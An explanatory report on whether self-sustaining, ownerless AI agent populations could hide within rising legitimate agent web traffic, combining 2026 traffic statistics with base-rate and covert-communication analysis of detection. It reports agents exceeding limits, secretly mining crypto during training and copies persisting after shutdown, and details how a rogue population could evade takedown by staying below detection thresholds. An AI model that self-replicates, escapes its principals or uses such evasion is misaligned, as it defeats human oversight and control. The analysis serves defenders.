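# Can rogue AI agents hide among legitimate ones, and would agent identity schemes expose them?

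## What is an ownerless agent population, and what could it hide among?

An ownerless agent population is a group of AI agents that keep themselves running and copy themselves while no person or organisation directs them or answers for them. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, running code or making payments, with little step-by-step direction. Worry about ownerless agents is fairly recent. It arose because agents have begun to earn and spend money, and because so many ordinary agents now work online that a few ownerless ones might not stand out.

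*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a program that runs in a loop. It plans a step, acts through the tools it has, observes the result and starts again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The loop can run without anyone at a keyboard, but it needs a computer, access to a model and money for both. A person or company normally supplies all three.

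That supplier is usually the agent's principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that answers for it. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that much of what a principal does goes unnoticed. The principal pays, sets the objective, and watches for and corrects drift in the agent's behaviour. An ownerless agent has no principal to do any of this.

### Ownerless, rogue and malicious

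An agent can be ownerless by design, by abandonment or by escape. Design is the simplest case. The developer Sigil describes the open-source program Automaton as a self-replicating agent with "No human operator required", and adds that if it cannot pay, it stops existing. (Somebody still has to start one.)

An agent is abandoned when its owner dies or loses the cryptographic keys that control it, or when the members of the online collective that owns it gradually leave. Hu and Fangting focus mainly on agents on blockchains, shared ledgers that thousands of computers maintain and no single party can alter. The ledger doesn't record the owner's death, and the agent keeps paying its bills from its wallet. Their paper is a work of speculative design, so they argue about what the technology permits rather than documenting cases of abandonment. They do cite one live system, Spore.fun, where since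 2024 agents have held their own wallets, issued crypto tokens to fund themselves and bred successors.

Escaped agents are harder to classify. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) separates an "escaped" AI, which acts beyond its owner's control, from an "orphan" whose guardian has vanished. Reid and colleagues discuss a "shadow population" of copies that persist after an organisation believes it has shut them down. They hold that the copies' actions remain attributable to that organisation, although no one oversees them. A court might therefore hold someone responsible for an agent that no one can switch off. When searching for such agents, it makes sense to count them as ownerless, since no one is acting as their principal.

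A rogue agent, unlike an ownerless one, is defined by acting against the wishes of those responsible for it, whether or not they still control it. A malicious agent is one that somebody has set to do harm. An agent can easily be ownerless, rogue or malicious without being the other two, though people often use all three words for the same fear.

In the experiment Running Unattended, a hobbyist opened accounts for a self-funding AI agent, gave it a prepaid card with $100 on it and stepped back. The agent has 60 days to earn $10,000, under rules that forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending to be human. It decides what to sell and at what price, but it still has a principal, and at last report it was following the rules.

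An agent that exceeds its limits during training or testing is rogue without being malicious. Axios (2026) reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* that a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had caught an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation during training. That agent still had an owner, because its trainers could find it and take responsibility for it. It would have become ownerless if it had copied itself to a machine they did not know about. The OpenAI test agents that exceeded their limits in 2026 raise the same issue on a larger scale.

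*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that people already use language models for mass spam, phishing and other confidence tricks. An agent that sends phishing emails for a fraudster is malicious but not rogue, because it does what its principal, the fraudster, wants.

An agent can also be ownerless and harmless. *The Agent Economy* (2026) treats the lack of an owner as a goal. It proposes agents with identities independent of any human operator, which would hold their own wallets, sign contracts and build reputations as "economic peers" of people.

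It can be hard to tell from outside which case applies. In September 2026 strangers began to receive emails from agents on a platform called iLands, asking for paid work so that they could keep running. Smith (2026) heard from at least six of them in two days and also posted an explanation by the platform's founder, Kaixin Tang. According to Tang, more than 27,000 agents "live" there. Each has a balance of credits that pays for its activity, and it is suspended when the balance reaches zero. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, treated the emails as a new kind of spam. A recipient could easily have taken the senders for ownerless agents supporting themselves, but a company ran the platform and, by Tang's account, covered much of the cost.

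### The self-sovereign agent

The most exact account of how an agent could do without a principal is that of Qu, Zhao, Zhang and Song, at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley. Their paper appeared in March 2026, and they revised it in April. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

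- **Operational independence:** it carries out tasks without real-time human oversight.
- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between providers, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its own strategies and tools when conditions change.

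Qu and colleagues treat these as matters of degree and arrange them in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Browse, run code and use services on a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the process or withdraws the credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold funds, buy services and cover its own costs | The host shuts down the one machine or account it depends on |
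| 3. Persistent | Start copies elsewhere and hand on its keys, rules and memory | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also test and install changes to its own strategies, tools and code | No single provider or authority can |

Two inequalities mark the steps. An agent reaches Level 2 when it breaks even, which means that its expected revenue over some period, a day or a week, at least equals its operating cost:

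E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs on the right are running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite figures that allow a rough estimate. One is for a model whose maker reports a running cost of about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week without pause. The other is for an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and, according to a LinkedIn post by its builder, earned about $200 in a week. An agent with that running cost and those earnings would have about $32 left for all the other costs, so it would be very close to breaking even, but the two figures come from different systems.

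Tang put average spending on iLands at about 230 credits a day per agent and the rate at roughly 1,000 credits to the dollar, so an average agent costs about 23 cents a day and all 27,000 together cost about $6,200 a day. Only 173 were in suspension, but that is weak evidence that the agents cover their own costs, because each starts with 3,000 to 10,000 credits, enough for two to six weeks at the average rate.

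The condition for Level 3 is a race. Persistence becomes practical when the rate at which the population starts working copies exceeds the rate at which others take copies down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

A rogue population here means many rogue agents that persist by obtaining their own resources and copying themselves. To survive, it must get enough money to start and run its copies, and it must start them at least as fast as defenders remove them. A population that starts five copies a week grows if defenders remove four and shrinks if they remove six, however much money it has. Defenders have to recognise a copy before they can take it down, so anything that slows recognition, such as hiding, lowers the takedown rate, λ_takedown, and lets a population survive with less money and slower copying.

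Self-sovereign agents are not necessarily ownerless, though. Qu and colleagues describe three ways the copies could handle money: each keeps its own wallet, all share one with the developer, or each pays the developer a share of its surplus as a sort of tax. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first, since developers want to profit. If they are right, early populations will tend to have a human beneficiary, perhaps a well-hidden one, and a trail of payments leading to that person.

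The two versions of the paper list different obstacles to ownerless agent populations. According to the March version, agents could already cover their costs on a range of tasks, but benchmarks tested them on isolated jobs, not on continuous work in a real market. That version also lists online platforms' countermeasures, such as identity checks, CAPTCHAs and bans on automated accounts; attacks in which hostile text tricks an agent into sending its money away; and the difficulty of adapting as prices and rules change.

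In the April version, Qu and colleagues are more pessimistic about agents' skill. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects, where the best agent they report succeeded 2.5% of the time. They add that no benchmark measures revenue and cost together, that small errors accumulate over long jobs, and that self-modifying agents often break things that used to work. They concede that the difficulty of self-funding helps explain the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents, though they think an agent need only be profitable in a narrow line of work, or some of the time.

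The 2.5% figure dates from October 2025, and Qu and colleagues write that the models are advancing rapidly, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The index also gives agents their projects, whereas Running Unattended had to find its own customers. By the end of its second day, it had recorded 24 visitors and no sales. According to its log, a similar AI-run business still showed $0 in revenue after about 200 days. Two small ventures prove little, but they suggest that finding paying customers is a separate obstacle from doing the work well.

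### Three places where it must meet others

A population that lives by earning and buying cannot keep to itself. It has to deal with outsiders in at least three places.

The first is websites, and the email and social media accounts that go with them, because the customers are there. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, the podcast host Bronsdon (2026) describes dealing with an iLands agent that used the name Sarah Kelly. It emailed an offer to write an article, sent a card payment link, delivered a draft and took a further fee for additions. Apart from the subject matter, a freelancer might have sent the same emails. Elsewhere on the web, such an agent would be among crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages in bulk for search or AI training, and agentic browsers, which are AI assistants that operate a real web browser to do a task for a user.

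Sellers of computing power are the second. The agent needs servers to run on and, unless it runs its own model, a company that sells access to one. Qu and colleagues name services of both kinds that accept cryptocurrency, and in 2026 the bitcoin wallet maker Alby publicised an agent that started a "child" bot and paid for its own infrastructure. A population could avoid these sellers by running on hacked machines, but it would have to break in and keep its access.

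Payment systems are the third. Banks want account holders to be people or registered companies, so a human had to open the accounts for Running Unattended. Controlling a cryptocurrency wallet requires only its key, so Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to rely on such wallets. The agents still need someone to accept their money, and Hu and Fangting argue that control of agents nobody can switch off would shift to these points, where issuers of dollar-linked tokens could freeze funds and websites could refuse service.

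A site's operator sees requests, a cloud company sees a customer account, and a payment firm sees a transfer. Reid and colleagues observe that no platform sits between all the participants on the open internet, so nobody is naturally placed to see the whole.

### Finding a few among many

The operator of any of these services faces the same problem as a shopkeeper checking for forged banknotes. Suppose a shop takes 1,010 notes in a week and 10 of them are fakes. The base rate, the share of fakes among all the notes, is about 1%. The cashier puts every note under a lamp, which flags 9 of the 10 fakes, a detection rate of 90%. It also flags 20 of the 1,000 genuine notes, a false-alarm rate of 2%. Of the 29 flagged notes, 9 are fake, so the precision, the share of flagged notes that are fake, is about 31%.

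The lamp is decent, but if a cashier trusted it, about two in three accusations would fall on honest customers. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the quality of the test. Rogue agents are like the fake notes, and the background, meaning all the legitimate agent activity a defender has to search through, is like the genuine ones. A false alarm means a paying customer's server is shut down or a shopper's purchase is blocked.

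The first question is whether growth in legitimate agent activity hides rogue agents, either by lowering the base rate of rogue activity or by making rogue agents' behaviour look ordinary. If it does, the second question is whether proof of identity would undo the effect.

Agent identity schemes use several kinds of proof. A signed agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, so that a site can check which key holder sent them. A delegation chain is a series of signed grants of authority leading from a principal to the agent that acts. An attestation is a signed statement, by a platform or a chip, about what software is running and where. Most such schemes aim to tie an AI's actions to a human principal, which *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls "thin" identity. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes making this a legal requirement. Under its proposal, nobody could register an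 agent that acts on its own behalf, and an agent cut off from its principal would lose its authority to act when its credential expired.

In late 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to assess whether agent identity schemes would work at scale. One reason for doubt is that, as Reid and colleagues note, many agents have no identity that others can check, and nobody who deals with them can force them to get one. Another is that an identity check tests whether an agent has an owner, not whether it behaves well. A fraudster's obedient agent might therefore pass, while a blameless agent with no owner, like those imagined in *The Agent Economy*, would fail.

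## How much legitimate agent traffic is there?

To work out a base rate, a defender needs to know how many legitimate agents there are, but the published figures for 2026 differ by a factor of hundreds. In one count, automated programs fetch more than 60% of web pages, while in another, AI agents make up 0.2% of the visitors to a set of websites. Both can be right because they count different things. An ownerless agent that has to earn and spend money could hide only in the kind of traffic measured by the smaller figure.

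No single provider sees all web traffic (Fortune, 2026), so each firm publishes what it sees on its own customers' sites. Most of these firms have a commercial interest in the results. Cloudflare, whose network handles more than a fifth of the web, sells tools for identifying and blocking crawlers. DataDome, HUMAN Security, Arkose Labs and the small analytics firm Quantable sell bot detection. Microsoft's analytics tool, Clarity, is free, but Microsoft published its first count of agents in a post announcing a new agent dashboard. High counts help sell bot protection, so Quantable's low count is more believable because it goes against the firm's commercial interest.

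### Bots and crawlers

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced on 3 June 2026 that bots had overtaken people on the web, which he had first expected to happen at the end of 2027. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) put the bots' share at about 56%, with a high of 62% during the previous week. By late November, Cloudflare's public tracker usually showed over 60%, according to Quantable's founder in Packer's *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (2026).

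Accounts differ on which requests this share covers. IBM's *The web's top user?* describes it as a share of all HTTP requests, the messages a browser or program sends to ask a site for anything. Fortune and Packer describe it as a share of requests for web pages. The bots' share depends on which requests are counted. When Packer looked up Cloudflare's figure for requests for JSON, a format in which apps and scripts fetch raw data, it was 39%.

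Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare report, says that "agent traffic" has passed a historic threshold, but the figure it gives, more than 50%, covers all traffic from bots, meaning any automated program, including ordinary search engines. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June gathered training data for AI models, up from 22% in spring 2025. Crawlers that mix search, training and agent use made over 36%.

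Other samples give lower shares. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, shows that bots make 35% of visits. About 28% of those bot visits are AI-related, or about 10% of all visits. In *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, Benjamin (2026) reports that the technology company 51Degrees found AI bots in 13% of more than 3 billion website sessions in the year to May 2026, up from 8% a year earlier.

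DataDome's totals for "AI agent requests" include crawlers, so they don't directly measure agent traffic. They rose from 12.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to 17.7 billion in the second, according to DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026), and then by another 41.5% to nearly 25 billion in the third, according to Pogorelec's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Two Meta crawlers, neither of which does anything for a user on the site, made 12.4 billion of the third-quarter requests, or 49.7%. One collects text to train Meta's models, and the other indexes pages so that Meta's AI can answer questions with current information.

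### Agents that act

DataDome also counts agentic browsers separately. They made 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September. DataDome recorded about 8.3 billion "AI agent" requests in an average month that quarter, so even in September, agentic browsers made only about 0.7% of them. The rest came from crawlers and other programs that fetch pages.

Muse, Meta's personal agent, made a third of September's agentic browser requests, although it was fully available only from 22 September. It runs a browser in the cloud and can fill in forms, book travel and make payments. Meta says that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up by 21 October, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day.

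HUMAN Security found the same surge on the sites it protects. Its total agent traffic in October was 2.6 times September's and about eight times August's, according to Rijo's *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (2026). Muse sent 59% of the requests. These ratios and shares don't show how large agent traffic is relative to other traffic.

In Microsoft's first study, Clarity found 5.2 million sessions involving AI agents between 13 August and 9 September on 230,511 of the websites and apps that use it. (A session is one visit, however many pages it includes.) The number of agent sessions grew by 88% in three weeks. Rijo (2026), in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*, objected that the study didn't give the starting volume, and an 88% rise means much less from a small base. A later post, Naghdy's *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse* (2026), puts the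 end point at almost 2 million sessions a week, so the starting point was about a million a week.

That is still very few per site. Packer divided the 5.2 million agent sessions by 230,511 projects and got an average of 23 per project over four weeks, less than one a day. Clarity didn't publish the human traffic on those sites, so Packer guessed at it. If the average project had 50,000 sessions a month, agents made about 0.05% of them, and if it had 10,000, about 0.25%.

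Packer measured 9.8 million visitors over the 30 days ending on 28 November and found that 44% were bots and 0.2% were AI assistants operating a real browser for a person. These agents made up 0.35% of the non-bot visitors, or about one in 300.

Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026), published four days after Packer's post, gives figures for both agents and people on 979 shopping sites, chosen because they had the most agent traffic. On the busiest day, 28 November, it detected 497,870 agent sessions and about 546.4 million human ones, so agents made up about 0.09% of sessions.

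The sites with the most agent traffic show a smaller share of it than Packer's customers, partly because Microsoft picked them by the number of agent sessions, which favours huge shops. They averaged more than 550,000 human sessions each that day. Clarity's table also lists only five operators, so any agent from another company would be either missing or counted as a person. Together, the two measurements suggest that recognisable acting agents make up between one in 1,100 and one in 300 of the visits that do not come from bots.

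| Source | What it counted | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, in Packer | Requests for web pages | Over 20% of the web, November | Bots over 60% |
| DataDome, in Pogorelec | Requests from AI programs, including crawlers | July to September | Nearly 25 billion |
| DataDome, in Pogorelec | Requests from agentic browsers | September | 58.2 million |
| Clarity, in Rijo | Sessions involving agents from three operators | 230,511 projects, 13 August to 9 September | 5.2 million |
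| Quantable, in Packer | Visitors using software that runs JavaScript | 9.8 million visitors, 30 days to 28 November | Agents 0.2%, bots 44% |
| Microsoft Clarity | Sessions involving agents from five operators | 979 shops, 28 November | 497,870, against 546.4 million human |

### Why the figures are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from whether a source counts pages or visitors. Suppose that in one hour 100 people each open five pages on a site, an agent opens ten pages for a shopper, and a crawler fetches 500 pages. The agent and the crawler account for 510 of the 1,010 pages, just over half. Now suppose the site's owner counts visitors with a tool that runs a JavaScript script in each page. A simple crawler downloads the text without running the script, so the tool records only the 100 people and the agent, which makes automated traffic about 1% of visitors.

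Comparisons over time can also mislead when the units differ. Akamai, another large network company, recorded nearly 4 million agent requests across its US commerce customers on Black Friday 2025. Clarity recorded 480,165 agent sessions on Black Friday 2026. The lower figure doesn't mean that agent traffic fell, because one session can easily contain eight or more requests and the two companies monitor different shops.

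In Packer's figures, bots make up over 60% of all page requests but 44% of visitors whose software runs JavaScript. Counting only agents that a person has sent, instead of all those bots, lowers the share from 44% to 0.2%, a factor of 220. Nearly all the difference therefore depends on which automated visitors count as agents, rather than on whether requests or visitors are counted.

Known Agents also separates AI agents from programs that download pages for training, programs that index pages for AI search, and assistants that fetch a page to answer a user's question. It reserves the term "AI agent" for software that uses an actual browser to complete tasks for a person. The fifteen most active types of bot on its list account for practically all bot visits. AI agents are not among them, and the smallest of the fifteen has a share of 0.2%.

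Estimates also depend on which sites are measured. Cloudflare sees a large share of the web, while DataDome's quarterly reports draw on about 400 large companies and Quantable has a few dozen customers. Packer points out that website owners tend to go to Cloudflare or Quantable because they think they have a bot problem, which probably raises both bot figures. Dates matter as well, because one product could change the totals greatly within weeks this year. Clarity's first study ended the day after Muse launched and covered only agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Three early estimates of Muse's share of agent traffic were 72%, 33% and 59%, partly because HUMAN and DataDome measured over different periods.

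Some agents do not declare themselves. Large crawlers usually state a name in each request, but Pogorelec notes that site owners who allow or block bots by name have no control over agents that use a regular browser and give no name. Arkose Labs reported that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it saw between July and September had no verified identity disclosure (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Arkose evidently recognised those sessions by other means, since it could count them. An unrecognised agent is counted as a person or an ordinary bot. Benjamin says that companies scraping websites for AI firms may likewise appear as human traffic in 51Degrees' data.

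The published figures for acting agents are therefore probably closer to a minimum than a total, and nobody knows how far short they fall. Muse is easy to count because it runs in the cloud. In a sample that DataDome examined, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from cloud and similar infrastructure, which few human shoppers use. Requests from an agent working through a browser extension on its user's own laptop would lack that clue.

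Clarity can also overstate agent activity, because it can't separate what an agent did from what its user did after taking over. A session in which a person typed in the card number still counts as an agent session.

### Which count matters for hiding

Crawlers give an ownerless agent little cover, because they read pages and don't open accounts, submit forms or pay for anything. A crawler that tried to buy a gift card would stand out at once. A rogue agent could pass for a crawler while it gathers information, and DataDome warns that impostors do use the names of well-known AI bots. But once a self-supporting agent starts to do business, the 25 billion requests no longer help hide it, and the relevant traffic is from legitimate agents that log in, fill in forms and buy.

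There is less legitimate agent traffic at each step towards a payment. Clarity's 979 shops recorded 5.1 million agent sessions from 18 to 30 November, about 400 per shop per day. Only 10,251 of those sessions included a purchase, less than one per shop per day, and a person may have completed some of those purchases. In HUMAN's October data, 1.9% of agent requests reached a checkout, although the number that did had roughly doubled in a month.

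In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments, shopping carts and forms, and four-fifths of those went to forms. Muse made 29.1 million requests on DataDome's network in its first 12 days of full availability. If the sample was typical, Muse sent an average of more than 200,000 requests a day to sensitive pages on that network alone.

Legitimate agent traffic is small in volume but widespread. Lagonsin reports that more than 65% of Arkose's customers had seen agents on logins, registrations or checkouts, across banking, gaming, technology and travel. A year or two ago, a bank could reasonably have treated any automated login as an attack, but now customers who use agents would complain.

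The size of a rogue population matters too. For example, iLands, the platform whose agents emailed strangers asking for work, has 27,000 agents. If each had visited one of Clarity's 979 shops once on 28 November, they would have added about 5% to the agent sessions there. They would have been almost invisible among 546 million human sessions, but only if they could pass for people.

None of these web counts covers email or social media, where an agent looking for paid work would probably spend much of its time. They also leave out most of what agents do without a browser. DataDome has begun to measure some of this non-browser activity by counting requests that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. This traffic was negligible before late April 2026 and then reached peaks of nearly 500,000 requests a day. About four in five of those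 requests were only to open a connection or find out what a service offered.

### How fast the background is growing

More crawler traffic is not the same as more cover for rogue agents. AI-related traffic across more than 75,000 DataDome customer sites rose 82.3% in the year to June 2026, according to Abu-Fadel's *DataDome says bad bot traffic jumped 124%* (2026). Acting agents have grown much faster, from a much lower base. Their requests to DataDome's customers grew 4.7-fold between August and September. Excluding Muse, they more than tripled, to 38.7 million. Rijo's *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (2026) reports that requests from AI programs to login pages grew eightfold in six months.

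It is hard to say how long this can last. At HUMAN's October growth rate of 2.6 times a month, Packer's 0.2% would pass 5% in under four months. At the 41.5% quarterly growth that DataDome found for AI traffic as a whole, it would take more than two years. Packer is sceptical of projections like the faster one, comparing them to plotting a newborn's growth over the first couple of months and concluding that the child will be 17 feet tall at three.

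There is reason to be cautious about the rise in agent traffic, because new products and promotions drive much of it. Meta paid Muse users $25 after their first $100 purchase over the Black Friday weekend, and its sessions at Clarity's shops then ran 53% above the average of the previous nine days. OpenAI's sessions at the same shops fell earlier in the holiday period before recovering on Cyber Monday. Perplexity's Comet browser, which had been popular earlier, lost 65% of its traffic between July and September. Across all operators, agent sessions at the 979 shops rose 23% in Thanksgiving week against the six days before, while human sessions rose 16%, so part of the increase was ordinary holiday shopping.

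The growth is also concentrated. Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of agent requests in HUMAN's October data and 97% of the agent sessions at Clarity's shops. HUMAN and Clarity count only the agents they can recognise, so they may miss smaller and less visible ones. Even so, most of the growing agent traffic comes from a few products made by two companies, and an ownerless agent running its own software would have to pass for one of those products to get the full benefit of hiding in that traffic.

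## Why does a larger background make rogue agents harder to find?

A defender can test agents individually or check whether total activity is higher than legitimate agents would produce. A larger background badly weakens individual testing. It weakens monitoring of the total much less if the defender knows how much activity is normal, but in 2026 nobody knows that with any accuracy for AI agents.

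### Testing one agent at a time

Suppose that N legitimate agents and R rogue agents use a service, and that a test has a detection rate t and a false-alarm rate f. The defender then has R·t correct flags and N·f false ones, which gives:

precision = R·t / (R·t + N·f)

Adding legitimate agents (N) produces more false flags but no more correct ones. When rogue agents (R) are rare, the false flags (N·f) usually far outnumber the correct ones (R·t), so precision is roughly (R/N) × (t/f). Ten times as many legitimate agents then cut precision to about a tenth.

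A test that detects 90% of rogue agents and falsely flags 1% of legitimate ones would flag 90 out of 100 rogue agents, regardless of how many legitimate agents there were. With 1 million legitimate agents, it would also flag 10,000 of them, so about 0.9% of the flagged agents would be rogue. With 10 million, it would flag 100,000 of them, and the rogue share would fall to about 0.09%. If staff investigated the flagged agents in random order, they would need about 110 investigations on average to find the first rogue agent in the smaller background and about 1,100 in the larger.

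The figure of 100 rogue agents is invented, since nobody knows how many there are. A background in the millions is more realistic, judging by Microsoft Clarity's weekly counts of agent sessions.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office network that writes 1 million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each affecting about ten records, so only 1 record in 50,000 relates to a break-in attempt. If a detector caught every break-in and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

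The detection rate matters much less in this example. At the stricter false-alarm rate, lowering detection from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of alarms that are real from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. In the published tests he compared with his requirement, several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

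Research on operators in power stations and paper mills also suggested to him that most people answering alarms would lose faith in a device that was wrong half the time. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more logs and he doubted that attacks would increase at the same rate. The worry about rogue agents today is the same, with legitimate agents in place of the logs.

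*StepShield* (2026), which compares detectors for rogue agents, includes the same calculation. Its best detector, a language model used as a judge, flagged 95.4% of the rogue cases and 5.6% of the others. Because 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, about 60% of its flags were correct. *StepShield* calls that base rate realistic, but it seems very high for a public service. If 1 agent in 10,000 were rogue, as in the example with 1 million agents, about 1 in 590 of the detector's flags would be correct.

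Few base rates have been measured, but one is lower still. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy server that recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts in about three months. Eight of them, or about one in a million, may have come from AI agents. AI-driven attacks are surely more common now, and the background was other hacking attempts rather than legitimate agents. Still, even a test that met Axelsson's standard of one false alarm in 100,000 would have produced about 81 false alarms alongside the eight possible agents. To identify agents, the researchers planted text designed to make a language model reveal itself and measured how quickly each attacker responded.

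### Keeping the false alarms down

If staff can handle only a fixed number of cases, the defender has to make the test stricter as the number of legitimate agents grows, and a stricter test misses more rogue agents. Keeping false alarms at 10,000, for example, requires a false-alarm rate of 1% among 1 million legitimate agents, 0.1% among 10 million and 0.01% among 100 million.

The size of that loss depends on how clearly the test separates the two groups. This example assumes that the test gives each agent a suspicion score, and that the scores of legitimate and rogue agents follow bell curves of equal width. If the test catches 90% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, the centres of the curves are about 3.6 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of a bell curve's width). If the defender then raises the cutoff score until only 10,000 legitimate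 agents exceed it, the detection rate falls to about 70% with 10 million legitimate agents and 46% with 100 million.

A defender who plans to block every flagged agent might want at least half of the flags to be right, which costs far more:

| Legitimate agents | Precision if f stays at 1% | Rogue agents caught, out of 100, with 10,000 false alarms | Rogue agents caught, out of 100, if half of all flags must be right |
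|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.9% | 90 | 36 |
| 10 million | 0.09% | 70 | 14 |
| 100 million | 0.009% | 46 | 4 |

Tightening the test reduces the effect of a larger legitimate population. With a hundred times as many legitimate agents, the defender with a fixed workload still catches about half as many rogue agents as before. But fewer than 1% of the agents that defender flags are rogue before the increase, and fewer than 0.5% are after it. That precision is good enough for choosing which agents to investigate but much too low for blocking any automatically.

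The bell curves are a convenient simplification. If legitimate agents produce extreme scores more often than a bell curve predicts, as odd but harmless software might, the defender has to raise the cutoff further and misses more rogue agents.

### Noticing that a population exists

A defender can sometimes tell that rogue agents are present without identifying any of them. Suppose legitimate agents produce an average of 1 million events a day, such as logins or purchases, each independent of the others. The daily total then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, the square root of the average. If the defender raises an alarm when the total is more than three standard deviations above the average, chance alone will set it off about once every two years.

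About 3,000 rogue events a day could therefore hide among 1 million legitimate ones. With 100 million legitimate events, the standard deviation is 10,000, so about 30,000 rogue events could hide. At exactly either number, though, the alarm would still go off about half the time.

When the background grows a hundredfold, from 1 million events to 100 million, the number of rogue events it can hide grows only tenfold, so their share of the total falls from 0.3% to 0.03%.

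The mathematics comes from research on covert communication, which studies how to send a message without anyone noticing it. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved a square-root law for radio. Alice transmits to Bob while a warden, Willie, tries to tell whether his receiver is picking up a signal or only random noise. The more readings Willie takes, the better he can average out the noise, so the longer Alice transmits, the weaker her signal has to be to stay hidden. Over n uses of the channel, she can send a number of bits proportional to the square root of n. If she tries to send many more, either Willie detects her almost certainly or Bob can't reliably read the message.

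The proof assumes that the noise follows a bell curve of fixed strength and that Willie knows its distribution. Alice and Bob also need to share a secret in advance.

Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, studied a case closer to counting agents. An authorised sender, Jack, sends data packets along a wire, and Alice inserts some of her own. Willie sees only the times at which packets pass. If Jack sends N packets, Alice can hide a number proportional to the square root of N. She can't do better, because Willie can count the packets and raise an alarm when the total exceeds what he expects by some multiple of its standard deviation.

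Their definition of hiding is stricter than the three-standard-deviation alarm, because Willie must do hardly better than guessing. They add his chance of a false alarm to his chance of missing Alice, and the sum is 1 for a blind guess. If the sum has to stay above 0.9, their proof shows that Alice can safely insert about 140 packets in 1 million, or 1,400 in 100 million. These numbers are smaller than 3,000 and 30,000, but they also grow tenfold when the traffic grows a hundredfold.

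Soltani and colleagues assume that Willie knows the statistical pattern of Jack's packets and that the gaps between those packets are independent. Agent traffic fits this model badly because agents of the same product respond to the same promotions, outages and updates, so their activity rises and falls together. The model also assumes that Willie can't tell who sent a packet. If every legitimate agent signed its requests, a defender could sort the events by sender instead of relying on the total.

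If a defender knows the normal level exactly, a rogue population also becomes easier to detect over time. Suppose it produces 1,000 events a day among 1 million legitimate ones. On any one day this excess is one standard deviation, which nobody would notice. Over 36 days the rogue events add up to 36,000, while the standard deviation of the 36-day total is only 6,000, so the excess is six standard deviations and would be obvious. A population that has to support itself cannot easily go quiet for a month. The square-root law alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to worry about rogue agents hiding in a crowd.

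### When nobody knows what is normal

A larger background is a much greater worry when the normal level of activity is uncertain. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains that a standard power detector can catch a covert sender who exceeds the square-root limit, provided the watcher knows how strong the noise is. For a defender watching agents, the equivalent of noise strength is the normal level of agent activity, which has to be estimated.

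If a defender expects 100 million events but could be wrong by 5% either way, any total from 95 million to 105 million looks normal. If legitimate agents actually produce 100 million events, another 5 million from rogue agents can go unnoticed in the total. That is more than 160 times the 30,000 that could go unnoticed if the defender knew the normal level exactly.

The number of rogue events that can hide now grows in proportion to the background, so a tenfold larger background hides ten times as many. Longer observation doesn't help, because adding more days doesn't correct a wrong estimate of the normal level. With 5% uncertainty in that level, the number hidden by the uncertainty exceeds the three-standard-deviation margin once there are more than about 3,600 background events, which is a small number for an online service.

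Radio researchers had also found that when the warden, Willie, is unsure of his noise level, the square-root law no longer holds and Alice can transmit covertly at a steady rate. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) objects that this result assumes the noise level that is worst for Willie, which overstates how well Alice hides. It proposes averaging over all possible noise levels instead.

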